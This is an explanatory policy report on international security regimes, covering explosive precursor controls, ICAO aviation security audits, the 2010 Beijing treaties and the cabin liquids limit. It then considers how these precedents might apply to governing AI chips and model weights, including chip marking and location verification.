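The World Customs Organization, which coordinates national customs services, started Global Shield that November with Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Participating countries share information about shipments of fourteen precursor chemicals so that officials can spot unusual orders or false paperwork. The programme does not ban any trade, and its value depends on what the police do with a warning. Before the Oslo attack, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of buyers from a Polish chemical supplier, and Breivik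 was on it. The commission that investigated the attack criticized the service for handling the tip too slowly.

On 2 August 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2370 on keeping weapons from terrorists. It recalled that states have had a duty since 2001 to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and urged them to cooperate against improvised explosive devices and trade in their components. It did not list chemicals for states to control, nor did it require states to license buyers.

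A treaty on explosive precursors would have a precedent in the UN drug trafficking convention of 1988. Under it, states monitor trade in listed chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and can ask for notice before some of them arrive. The National Research Council thought American drug-precursor controls were perhaps the most relevant model for explosives. Drug precursors also have lawful uses, so such uses alone cannot explain why no similar treaty covers explosive precursors.

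One likely reason is that ammonium nitrate is a bulk farm product, so requiring notice of every export would produce far more paperwork and affect countries that depend on imported fertilizer. Another is that many bombers buy their materials in the country they attack, as the Oklahoma City bombers did, and border controls would not affect those purchases. Governments could instead agree on common rules for shops and farm suppliers, as EU members have. But most would gain little from another country's domestic checks unless that country's fertilizer was reaching bombers on their own territory.

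## Security audits and the Beijing treaties after September 11

Governments have a direct interest in security checks at foreign airports, because aircraft from those airports land on their territory. They gain little from checks at another country's fertilizer shops. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers seized four airliners in the United States, flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. Within three months ICAO had tightened its security standards, and in 2002 it began to audit whether states met them. Its members also wanted new treaties on attacks against aviation, which took nine years to produce and almost eight more to enter into force.

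### What Annex 17 requires

ICAO's Council adopted Annex 17 in March 1974 and had amended it at least eighteen times by 2024, since amendments to an annex need no ratification.

Each state must name an authority responsible for aviation security, and that authority writes a national security programme. Airports and airlines write their own programmes consistent with it. The rules on prevention cover who may enter restricted areas and how staff screen passengers, cabin bags, checked bags, cargo and mail. Newer rules cover cyberattacks and the public areas of terminals, where the Rome and Vienna gunmen attacked in 1985. Each state must also plan how it will respond to a hijacking and share information about threats.

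The quality control rules require national inspectors to inspect airports and test their screening, for example by trying to get a dummy weapon past it. Inspectors must have the legal power to make an airport fix any problems they find. Annex 17 rarely specifies equipment, and most of the detail is in a manual that ICAO does not publish.

All four aircraft hijacked on September 11 were on domestic flights, which Annex 17 had covered only by recommendation. On 7 December 2001 the Council adopted a tenth amendment, and from July 2002 states had to apply the Annex's principles to domestic flights as far as practicable. That qualification lets a government decide that full screening at a small airfield would cost too much. The amendment also strengthened the rules on quality control and access to restricted areas. In 2002 the Council amended the annex on aircraft operations to require reinforced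 cockpit doors on large passenger aircraft from November 2003. The deadline for screening all checked bags followed in 2006.

### How an audit works

Until 2002, ICAO assessed a country's airport security only when its government asked. The Universal Security Audit Programme replaced this with regular, mandatory audits of every member, according to International Airport Review's *A roadmap to better security*. Early audits found that many governments did not effectively oversee security at their own airports.

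At first ICAO audited every state in turn, in two rounds that ended in 2013. Since 2015 it has used what it calls a continuous monitoring approach, under which it sets priorities by risk. A typical audit goes like this:

1. In June ICAO announces which states it will audit the following year.
2. The government fills in a questionnaire and sends its laws and security programmes.
3. Auditors visit the responsible agencies and selected airports. For some audits they check only documents.
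4. They mark each of a standard set of "protocol questions" as satisfactory or not, and leave out any that do not apply.
5. ICAO sends the government a confidential report, and the government answers with a plan to correct the faults.

Thailand's audit in November 2025 lasted two weeks. The auditors visited the civil aviation authority, the immigration and customs services, the consular department, two airports and an air traffic control centre, among other places, according to The Nation's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025).

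The audits are mandatory, but ICAO needs the government's cooperation to carry them out. In a progress report to its Assembly, ICAO (2025) said that states asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the security audits in 2022–2024. Many asked too late for ICAO to schedule another country in their place.

The protocol questions fall under eight "critical elements" of a state's oversight, such as quality control and the resolution of security concerns. For each element, ICAO divides the number of satisfactory answers by the number of questions that apply, then averages the eight results to get the state's score (Ibiyemi, 2024, *Nigeria’s performance in latest ICAO USAP-CMA audit declines to 71.04%*). If 30 questions apply under quality control and the auditors mark 18 answers satisfactory, the state gets 60 per cent for that element.

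Each element counts equally, so a failed question lowers the total score more when its element has fewer questions. One failure takes off 1.25 points if the element has ten questions and 0.25 if it has fifty.

### Global scores and their limits

At the end of 2024 the average score for states' oversight systems was 72.01 per cent. ICAO's separate indicator of compliance with the Annex 17 standards stood at 70.65 per cent. Quality control was the weakest element of oversight, at 55.60 per cent. Among the faults ICAO reports in audited states:

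- 73 per cent had rules that did not accurately reflect every Annex 17 standard or gave too little guidance on applying them.
- 61 per cent had not set minimum detection settings for screening equipment.
- 48 per cent had not made sure that all their screeners were certified.
- 43 per cent had not ensured detailed enough procedures for screening passengers and their bags.

Of the 188 states audited so far, 87 scored above 75 per cent for oversight. ICAO wants 65 per cent of states to reach that level by 2027. If it counts all 193 members, about 39 more must reach it. According to International Airport Review's *ICAO’s evolving framework on aviation security*, ICAO will measure progress partly by voluntary self-reporting. Governments may well rate themselves higher than auditors would.

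An audit score measures whether a state has rules, inspectors and procedures, and how well it applies them during the audit, not how likely a screener is to find a bomb. A country with good paperwork and tired screeners could score well. Similarly, an FAA inspector found that Pan Am's Frankfurt operation met the minimum requirements two months before Lockerbie.

Audit scores also go out of date. ICAO carried out 84 security audits from 2022 to 2024, 13 of them based only on documents. At that rate it would need about seven years to audit every member once, though it can audit risky ones sooner.

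Scores are also difficult to compare over time. Nigeria's fell from 96.3 per cent in 2015 to 71.04 per cent in its latest audit. Its security may have got worse, but ICAO had also revised the questions, and it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed to the fall. ICAO also recently changed how it calculates the compliance indicator, and says it therefore cannot compare the new figure with earlier ones.

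The audits' effect on attacks is even harder to judge. For its older programme of safety audits, ICAO has compared fatal accidents since 1999 with the number predicted from earlier accident rates. The actual number is far lower, although ICAO credits several efforts, not just the audits. It offers no such analysis for security, where incident numbers are small and erratic. *Will the new ICAO-Beijing instruments build a Chinese wall*, a law article on the 2010 treaties, cites ICAO figures of about twenty incidents a year from 2007 to 2010, five in 2011 and nine in 2012.

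### Significant security concerns

Auditors raise a "significant security concern" when a government creates an immediate risk by letting flights continue without applying critical parts of Annex 17. The government first gets a chance to fix the problem, and if it doesn't, ICAO posts the concern on a secure website for its members. Between 2022 and 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO posted them. After a concern is posted, a later mission gathers evidence of the corrections, and a committee decides whether the state has resolved it.

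ICAO identified ten concerns from 2022 to 2024, and states resolved four. At the end of 2024, 24 were still open, in 11 states. At least 14 of these must date from before 2022, so some governments had left what ICAO considers an immediate risk unresolved for at least three years.

ICAO cannot penalize these states, but other governments can require extra screening of their flights, send inspectors or refuse the flights. They may hesitate to do this to an ally or a major trading partner.

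The public cannot add much pressure because it does not know which states they are. In the same report, ICAO names the six countries with open safety concerns (Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe) but gives only totals for security. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of badly screened airports would help a bomber choose an airport, but it also protects governments from embarrassment. Governments can release their own results, and good results are easier to release. The press article *Uganda Aviation Scores Above Regional and Global Averages* (Tuhaise, 2025) reported Uganda's score of 81.6 per cent alongside the global average of 72.36 per cent.

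### What the Beijing treaties added

Immediately after September 11, the ICAO Assembly told the Council to review whether the existing treaties could deal with new threats, according to *Will the new ICAO-Beijing instruments build a Chinese wall*. Those treaties covered the attacks fairly well. The hijackers had committed offences under both the Hague Convention and the 1971 Montreal Convention, and the Montreal Convention also applied to accomplices who never boarded. Although the flights were domestic, a foreign state that was party to the treaties and found a suspect would still have had to extradite or prosecute them.

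Other cases fell outside the old treaties. Someone who sprays poison over a city from a crop-duster may not endanger any aircraft. The Hague Convention required a hijacker to be on board, so it did not cover someone who takes over an airliner's controls by hacking them from the ground.

A conference in Beijing adopted two treaties on 10 September 2010. Between its parties, the Beijing Convention takes the place of the 1971 convention and the 1988 protocol on airport attacks. The Beijing Protocol amends the Hague Convention. The text in Centre for International Law's *Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Relating to International Civil Aviation* (2010) keeps the old offences and adds these:

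- using an aircraft in service to cause death, serious injury, or serious damage to property or the environment
- releasing a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or explosive, radioactive or similar substances, from an aircraft in a way that causes or is likely to cause such harm
- using such weapons or substances against an aircraft or on board it, with the same result
- transporting certain weapons and related materials by air

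The Convention also defines air navigation facilities to include signals, data, information and systems. This definition removes most of the doubt about whether jamming a radio signal is an offence, and it should cover corrupting navigation data without touching any equipment.

Under the Protocol, hijacking includes taking control of an aircraft "by any technological means", and the hijacker no longer has to be on board. The offence now applies whenever the aircraft is in service, as under the 1971 convention, and extends to organizers and accomplices on the ground.

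Both treaties let police act earlier by requiring states to make it a crime to agree with others to commit an offence, or to contribute to a group's plan to commit one, even if nobody attempts the attack. States must also establish jurisdiction over offences committed by their nationals, and may do so for offences committed against their nationals.

The most important change to the older rules is that a state can no longer refuse extradition solely because it regards the offence as political. The rule appears in both the Beijing Convention and the amended Hague text, which is printed in ICAO's *Final Act of the International Conference on Air Law* (2010). A state can still refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is a pretext for persecuting someone over matters such as religion or political opinion, and it can still submit the case to its own prosecutors instead.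 Governments were unwilling to rule out political refusals in the 1970 Hague treaty, but they had accepted the rule by 1997 in a UN convention on terrorist bombings.

### Disputes over transport and military forces

The transport offence was one of the two main disputes. It sets a different test for each kind of cargo:

| Cargo | When carrying it is an offence |
|---|---|
| Explosive or radioactive material | The person knows that someone intends to use it, or threaten to use it, to cause death, serious injury or damage in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government or international organization |
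| A biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | The person knows what it is |
| Nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it | The person knows that it is for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear work outside international safeguards |
| Equipment, materials, software or related technology that significantly helps to design, make or deliver such a weapon | The person has no lawful authorization and intends that use |

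An airline that unknowingly carries a sealed crate of centrifuge parts therefore commits no offence. A government could still reasonably question why an aviation treaty covers such cargo, since it poses no danger to the aircraft. The obvious reasons are that air freight moves such parts quickly and that a suspect caught in transit might otherwise escape trial.

The Convention also exempts activities involving nuclear material and dual-use technology if they involve a party to the Convention and are consistent with that party's rights and duties under a non-proliferation treaty it has joined. This helps the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan are not parties to that treaty and could rely on the exemption much less. None of the three has joined the Beijing Convention, but most other states have not joined either.

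Intention is hard to prove when the cargo is a machine tool or a piece of software. Russia addressed this with a reservation when it joined in 2022. It will apply the dual-use rule only to items covered by its own control lists, by treaties it has joined or by the export control groups it belongs to. A customs officer can check a list much more easily than establish what a shipper intends, but a new technology stays outside the offence until it is added to a list.

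The transport offence is closer to an input control than any other provision in ICAO's treaties on crime. It punishes people who move material for an attack, but it does not require states to license sellers, mark products or inspect cargo, as a full input control might.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the treaties should cover armed forces. The 1971 convention excluded only military, customs and police aircraft, so a soldier who shot down an airliner from the ground could arguably commit an offence under it. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine relied on that convention in 2023 when they sued Iran at the International Court of Justice over an airliner that Iranian forces had shot down in January 2020. The Beijing treaties exclude acts by armed forces in an armed conflict that are governed by the laws of war. They also exclude acts by a state's military in its official duties, to the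 extent that other international law governs them, so a similar lawsuit would be harder to bring under these treaties.

Governments that wanted the exclusion could argue that the laws of war already govern when soldiers may attack, and that a second set of rules would cause confusion. The treaties also state that the exclusion does not make unlawful acts lawful. The objection is that the exclusion exempts states from a rule they apply to everyone else. Singapore has since declared that it understands the exclusion to cover civilians who direct official military activities, or who support them under formal military command.

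The conference approved the Convention by 55 votes to 14 and the Protocol by 57 to 13. ICAO's record does not list which states voted for or against. By contrast, nobody voted against the Hague Convention as a whole in 1970, and delegates adopted the marking convention by consensus in 1991.

### Parties and major states outside

The Beijing Convention entered into force on 1 July 2018, after Turkey deposited the twenty-second ratification on 31 May, according to ICAO's *Entry into force of the Beijing Convention 2010*. The Beijing Protocol, which also needed 22 ratifications, had entered into force on 1 January 2018, according to Overheid.nl's *Protocol supplementary to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure*.

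The Convention had 56 parties at the start of 2026. Saudi Arabia, North Macedonia, Zambia and Grenada joined between April and June, according to ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities*, bringing the total to 60. The Protocol had 57 parties in February and also reached 60, because North Macedonia, Zambia and Grenada each joined it at the same time as the Convention. The 1971 convention has 190 parties. The convention on marking plastic explosives reached 157 when Iran joined on 30 June 2026.

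France, Germany, Russia and China are parties to the Beijing Convention, although China does not apply it in Hong Kong or Macao. The United States and Britain signed on the first day but have not ratified, according to ICAO's *Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Relating to International Civil Aviation*. Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Spain and Nigeria also signed that day and have not ratified, nor has Australia, which signed in 2013. India, Japan and Canada have not signed. Only 18 states signed on the first day, so at most 18 of the 55 that supported the Convention's text did so, and 11 of those 18 signatories have still not ratified.

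Some parties have also limited their obligations. Saudi Arabia declared that it need not cooperate with countries with which it has no diplomatic relations. Turkey made a similar declaration, which Cyprus considers invalid. Yet the duty to extradite or prosecute is most useful between hostile governments, because friendly ones can usually settle a case without it. Singapore interprets the duty as allowing it to hold a suspect under its preventive detention laws instead of sending the case for prosecution.

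In 2025, ICAO's Assembly was still urging states to ratify both treaties as a way to deal with cyberattacks on aviation, according to ICAO's *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026).

### Why these treaties were slower than those of 1970 and 1971

| Treaty | From the ICAO Assembly's request to signature | Ratifications needed | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
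| Hague Convention, 1970 | 27 months | 10 | 10 months |
| Montreal Convention, 1971 | 15 months | 10 | 16 months |
| Beijing Convention, 2010 | About 9 years | 22 | 7 years 9 months |
| Beijing Protocol, 2010 | About 9 years | 22 | 7 years 3 months |

The higher threshold accounts for part of the second delay. Switzerland supplied the Beijing Convention's tenth ratification in December 2014, according to the dates in Overheid.nl's *Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Relating to International Civil Aviation*. If the threshold had been ten, as in 1971, the Convention would have entered into force more than three years earlier, but still over four years after signature.

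The dispute over transport explains less of states' resistance to the Convention than one might expect, because the Protocol has no transport offence and fared little better. The Protocol drew 13 votes against, only one fewer than the Convention. It entered into force just six months earlier and now has the same number of parties. The comparison is imperfect, since governments negotiated the two texts together and may treat them as a package. Both texts also contain the clause on armed forces, which may have put states off.

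Existing law better explains the delays in ratifying the Beijing Convention. In 1970 a state that wanted a hijacker back often had no treaty to rely on. By 2010 nearly every state had joined the Montreal Convention, which still applies between governments that have not both joined the Beijing Convention. Within three weeks of September 11, the UN Security Council had also ordered all states to deny terrorists safe haven and bring them to justice. A government that delays ratifying the Beijing Convention therefore loses little in an ordinary bombing or hijacking case. The 1988 airports protocol fits this explanation, since it filled a clear gap and entered into force in 17 months.

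ICAO could also change its standards without waiting for parliaments, and it used them for the most urgent measures after September 11. The availability of standards cannot by itself explain a slow treaty, because ICAO's security standards, Annex 17, already existed in 1988. But standards were more useful after the 2001 attacks than after earlier ones, because a duty to prosecute has little effect on hijackers who intend to die, while a reinforced cockpit door can stop them. The ICAO Council adopted the cockpit door rule more than eight years before the Beijing conference.

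## Limits on liquids in cabin baggage since 2006

On 10 August 2006, the British government abruptly banned all hand baggage on flights leaving the country. Police had uncovered a plot to destroy about ten airliners flying from Heathrow to North America with liquid explosives hidden in soft-drink containers. Courts later convicted the plotters of offences including conspiracy to murder (Calder, 2026, *Airport security rules*). Governments soon replaced the ban with a limit on liquids that they described as temporary, but many airports still applied it in late 2026.

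### From a hand-baggage ban to 100 millilitres

A week after the ban, ICAO's Council held a special meeting on the plot. Britain let hand baggage back on board but restricted liquids, and the United States, Canada and other European countries also restricted liquids. By the end of September the TSA, which runs American checkpoints, was letting passengers carry small containers of liquid in a clear quart-sized bag.

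The European Commission's public Q&A, *Aviation security* (2006), describes the EU's new rules as very close to the American ones. The EU rules applied from 6 November, 88 days after the British ban, at airports in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Switzerland. Each container could hold at most 100 millilitres, and all of a passenger's containers had to fit into one clear, resealable bag of up to one litre. The rules also covered gels, pastes and aerosols, including toothpaste and shaving foam. They exempted medicines, baby food and, with some precautions, goods from airport shops.

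On 1 December ICAO recommended the same limit to all its members. UN News' *UN issues guidelines to thwart terrorists from blowing up planes* (2006) called the guidelines "interim".

### A government order, a secret annex and confidential letters

Britain and the United States limited liquids through different legal routes. British ministers could order the first ban because the Aviation Security Act 1982 already let them give directions to airports and airlines. In the United States, the TSA could change what its officers let through without a new statute.

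The EU limited liquids through a binding law, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1546/2006* (2006), which amended the European Commission's existing rules on aviation security. The Commission adopted it on 4 October without a vote in the European Parliament. A committee of officials from the member states had backed the proposal a week earlier, according to Agence Europe's *Regulatory committee for civil aviation security gives positive opinion* (2006).

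The EU kept the annex containing the limit secret, although it had put the terms on posters for passengers. Tony Bunyan, the editor of the civil liberties group Statewatch, wrote in the group's *EU* that nothing in the annex needed to be secret. In 2009 the EU's highest court held, in a case about other items banned from the cabin, that an unpublished regulation cannot impose obligations on individuals (European Court of Justice, *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced*, 2009). By that reasoning, the liquids limit could not have bound passengers while its text remained secret.

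ICAO issued the limit through three confidential letters to members between December 2006 and July 2007, not as a standard in Annex 17. It later described the letters' contents as guidelines "recommended to States". No government had to comply or to notify ICAO if it did not. One ICAO paper gives the recommended deadline as 31 March 2007, but Airports Council International, the airports' trade association, gives 1 March. In August 2007, the association complained in *A Global Solution to the Problems Associated with the Additional Security Restrictions* that adoption was still incomplete and poorly coordinated.

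A treaty would have added little, because each government controls the checkpoints at its own airports and could apply the limit without handing over a suspect or giving up an export. Governments that worried about foreign airports had other ways to press them. The United States imposed strict liquids rules on flights to the country. Staff at EU airports at first confiscated duty-free bottles from passengers changing planes after a flight from a country outside the EU's rules. That gave foreign airports and their shops a reason to adopt compatible rules, and the EU later accepted sealed purchases from certain airports in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Canada.

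### Why governments limited volume

The Commission explained that airport machines in 2006 could not identify liquids, even water, quickly enough for routine screening. The choice was therefore between banning all liquids and allowing only amounts too small to be dangerous. Explosives experts advised the Commission that the contents of a 100-millilitre container could not destroy an aircraft.

A passenger could still carry many small containers, so the rule also had to limit the total volume. Having screeners add up the capacities of dozens of bottles would, in the Commission's words, "delay flights for hours and drive screeners mad". American tests had found that a one-litre bag packed with small containers holds only about half a litre of liquid, which the Commission's advisers considered safe. A screener can check the bag at a glance without knowing what is in it.

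The 2006 plotters planned to make their own explosives from chemicals with ordinary uses. Unlike Semtex, these explosives would not come from a factory that governments could regulate. Governments could restrict sales of the chemicals, but the EU did not do so until eight years after the plot. Airports could enforce a rule on liquids immediately, because every passenger already had to pass through a security checkpoint.

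The limits were also easy to impose on passengers, because each loses only a little time or a bottle of shampoo, and they are not organized like the gun owners who opposed taggants in powder. The Commission was more protective of airport shops. It said it did not want to "ruin this industry" and told passengers that they could buy drinks after the checkpoint.

### Cost, delay and the charge of security theatre

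Airports Council International reported that the extra checks had cut the number of passengers an ordinary screening lane could handle in an hour by as much as 25 per cent. An airport with that loss would need a third more lanes for the same traffic. Airports had hired 10 per cent more screening staff on average, which suggests that 25 per cent was near the worst case. Some had also given up shop space for new lanes. Large hubs typically had to dispose of two tonnes of surrendered items a day, mostly in landfill, and transfer passengers at Zurich alone lost more than €22,000 worth of duty-free goods a day, or about €8 million a year. The association wanted governments to pay more of the cost of security, so it had a reason to stress the damage.

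The quantities surrendered had not fallen even at airports where the limit had applied for almost a year. Infrequent flyers did not know the rule, and the association saw signs that others ignored it because they thought it made no sense.

Critics have often called the liquids limit "security theatre", a phrase that the American security specialist Bruce Schneier popularized for measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They have some good arguments. Police stopped the 2006 plot before anyone reached a checkpoint. Screeners also throw confiscated bottles away as ordinary rubbish, so they evidently do not expect any to be dangerous.

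On 5 September 2007 the European Parliament voted 464 to 158 for a resolution on whether the limit on liquids was proportionate. Parliament asked the Commission to review the limit urgently and to repeal it if no further conclusive facts emerged in its favour. The repeal clause passed more narrowly, by 382 votes to 298, according to Schneier (2007) in *European Parliament Moves to Undo Airplane Liquid Ban*. He approved, arguing that security is a trade-off.

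The resolution was not binding, and the Commission rejected it the same day. Jacques Barrot, the transport commissioner, replied that Europe "must not show any sign of weakness" (Dawn, *EU spurns proposal on air liquids ban*, 2007). His reply did not answer the request for facts. The Commission's 2006 explanation was a better defence, since the threat was real and the machines could not deal with it. Even a limit that can be evaded can be useful, because it can complicate a plot and give the police more chances to discover it.

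Nobody seems to have measured how much the limit contributes to security. An absence of liquid bombs would be weak evidence that it works, since few people may have tried to use one, and something else might have stopped those who did. The critics are therefore right that governments have not demonstrated the benefit, but "theatre" is too strong a word, because the limit does reduce how much liquid a passenger can bring aboard.

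### Scanners that can examine liquids

Airports and governments expected technology to replace the limit. The European Commission said in an amendment, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 915/2007* (2007), that temporary measures should apply "until technical solutions become available". As a first step, EU airports had to begin screening duty-free liquids and liquid medicines with special detectors by the end of January 2014, according to the European Commission's *Liquids, aerosols and gels*. The 100-millilitre limit remained for other liquids.

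The eventual replacement was computed tomography (CT), which airports already used on checked bags. An ordinary X-ray machine produces a flat picture in which one bottle looks much like another, whereas a CT scanner produces a three-dimensional model. According to Centrum.cz's *Pravidlo 100 ml v příručním zavazadle padá i ve Vídni*, software then estimates each item's density and a measure of which chemical elements it contains, and uses both to recognize explosives. If something triggers an alarm, staff can see which bottle to take out. Thick foods such as honey are still difficult to screen and may need a search by hand.

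In 2019 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, promised that major airports would ease the 100-millilitre rule by 2022. A later government moved the deadline to 1 June 2024. London City lifted its limit in 2023, but other airports were not ready in time. About a week after the new deadline, the Department for Transport ordered the airports that had the scanners to go back to 100 millilitres and apply individually for permission to allow more.

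In the EU too, some airports had relaxed the limit where they used scanners that met the C3 standard, which lets passengers leave liquids and electronics in their bags. They had to restore it from 1 September 2024. According to Centrum.cz, the Commission said that some configurations of the scanners had a technical problem and that it was not responding to a new threat. Al Bayan's *مؤامرة 2006 تتحكم في حقيبتك.. هل ينتهي كابوس الـ100 مل في المطارات؟* (2026) reports that airports complained. Those that had bought the scanners early had paid for a benefit they could no longer offer.

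On 25 July 2025 the Commission approved one scanner configuration for containers of up to two litres. Rome's main airport raised its limit the next day, but others had to wait for upgrades. *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres* (Corry, 2026) reports that Shannon, in Ireland, had installed its scanners in 2021 but could not lift the limit until 7 September 2026. Al Bayan reports that the European equipment list of September 2026 still had only one configuration cleared for two litres.

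### The position in late 2026

news.at's *Flüssigkeiten im Handgepäck* (2026) lists the rules at several European airports. With Shannon and the United States added, the position was:

| Airport or country | Largest container in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rome Fiumicino | 2 litres since July 2025, but 100 ml on some direct flights to the United States and Israel |
| London Heathrow | 2 litres since January 2026 |
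| Zurich | 2 litres since June 2026, but 100 ml for transfer passengers |
| Vienna | 2 litres since July 2026 |
| Shannon and Munich | 2 litres since September 2026 |
| Frankfurt | 2 litres at most checkpoints, 100 ml at the rest |
| Amsterdam and the main Spanish airports | 100 ml |
| United States | 100 ml (3.4 ounces) |

Heathrow's upgrade cost £1 billion. Vienna bought 35 scanners for about €25 million, or roughly €700,000 each. Amsterdam has scanners that let passengers leave liquids in their bags, but it still limits each container to 100 millilitres. Stansted, Luton and Manchester also had the old limit when Heathrow finished its upgrade, according to Afar's *Getting Through Security at London’s Heathrow Airport Just Got Much Easier*. Because limits differ between airports, a passenger can fly out with a bottle of sun cream larger than 100 millilitres and have to surrender it on the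 way home.

The United States has committed about $781 million to CT scanners, according to International Business Times' *TSA's CT Scanners Now Installed at Hundreds of US Airports in 2026* (2026), but has not changed its general limit on liquids. In late 2024 David Pekoske, then head of the TSA, said the end of the limit was "not around the corner", as quoted in The Points Guy's *London's Heathrow Airport ends carry-on liquids restrictions*. In September 2026 officials were considering allowing full water bottles at some checkpoints for members of PreCheck, a programme for travellers the government has vetted in advance. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reports that the agency lacked the money to do this nationwide and was not ready to drop the other restrictions.

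### A temporary rule without an end date

The EU did not approve a scanner that could replace the limit under the revised tests until almost nineteen years after the plot. Technology and the way governments planned to end the rule both explain much of the wait. Governments set no expiry date and tied the rule's removal to equipment that others had to develop, test, buy and install. The EU regulation provided for reviews, but neither these nor the Parliament's vote ended the limit.

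Officials also had little to gain from moving faster. They would get the blame if they lifted the limit and someone then used a liquid bomb, while airports and passengers bore the burden of keeping it. The scanners had to pass detection tests, but the limit never had to pass a comparable test of whether it prevented attacks. Regulators could also withdraw permission for the scanners after an airport had paid for them.

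One clear benefit of tying the limit's removal to scanner certification was that, when the Commission found a fault in 2024, it could return to a rule that airports and passengers already knew. A fixed deadline might have forced airports to accept large bottles before their machines could check them reliably.

An expiry date would have forced governments to defend the limit every few years, perhaps with the facts that the Parliament wanted. But a rule that needs regular renewal can lapse despite wide support, as the American chemical-security programme did in 2023.

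## What the precedents suggest for AI chips and model weights

The limit on liquids was easy to enforce because every passenger already went through a checkpoint. Some researchers and legislators think the specialized chips that developers use to build advanced AI could serve as a similar checkpoint. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which supply the processing power, or compute. Training produces a set of numbers called model weights, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file.

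A treaty modelled on the 1991 marking convention might therefore work for chips but not for weights. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But export controls alone do not give officials a way to check who has a chip after its sale, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### The marking convention duty by duty

Applied to AI, the convention's main provisions would look roughly like this:

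| Provision | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Marking at manufacture | Chipmakers build a digital identity into each chip | Developers put a hidden pattern in each model |
| Control of movement | Customs officers check shipments against licences | Officers have nothing to inspect, because copies travel over the internet |
| Elimination of old stock | Owners register, update or retire the chips they have | Owners delete old models, but nobody can confirm that no copies remain |
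| Military exemption | Armed forces keep some chips outside the system | Armed forces keep some models outside it |
| Technical annex | A list of chips, by performance | A list of models, by training compute or ability |
| Expert commission | Engineers revise the list and the approved checks | Specialists test models and revise the list |

The duty on manufacturers fits chips well. Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, builds a digital certificate into each of its data-centre chips during production, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The chip uses this certificate to sign data about itself, so a remote server can confirm which chip it is. Like a detection agent in explosives, the certificate is useful only if someone checks for it.

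The cost of marking a chip can also be small relative to its price. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. Ansari describes a design that would add 10,000 small security circuits to an H100 to meter its use, taking up less than 1 per cent of the chip. By contrast, adding the detection agent DMNB to blasting explosives could have more than doubled their price.

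Customs officers can open a crate of chips, although smugglers evidently get many past them. An American senator's office said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Thieves can send stolen model weights abroad electronically, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place.

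Chips already in use would be expensive to replace, but large numbers of them would be hard to hide, partly because they draw so much electricity. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies trace them through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections. Under their proposal, owners could then keep no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The marking convention relies on governments' own reports about their stocks and has no comparable measures.

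Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Unlike an explosive, which is destroyed when used, a model can run any number of times. A government acting in good faith could order everyone to delete the file, but it could not confirm that they had.

A military exemption would leave a larger gap for AI than it does for explosives. Unmarked explosive inside an artillery shell is of little use to a bomber until someone takes the shell apart, but a military data centre can switch to training a different model without anyone moving a chip. The convention's 15-year transition for military stocks would also be far too long for AI, since the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to an estimate cited by Ansari.

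The same growth in training compute would make a technical annex hard to maintain. The convention defines the explosives it covers partly by a vapour pressure that has stayed the same since 1991. The EU's AI Act also uses a fixed threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk. But training compute has doubled about every six months. A change to the explosives annex takes effect at least 360 days after the ICAO Council sends it to the parties, and compute would roughly quadruple in that time.

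Training compute is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem or giving it tools, neither of which adds to its training compute.

An expert commission for AI would have plenty of work, unlike the explosives commission, which went more than ten years without meeting. But governments might not trust an AI commission with much power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would decide when states could relax limits on training. Finke warns that governments could disagree with the council about the risks, and would be less likely to join if they might lose control to it. Parties to the marking convention accept changes to its annex without ratifying them, but both changes so far were narrowly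 technical.

### Location checks on chips

Location checks are the closest equivalent of detection agents. One method, known as ping-based verification, works like this:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 200 kilometres away. The chip's owner can make it seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. CSET, a research centre in Washington, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to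 show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

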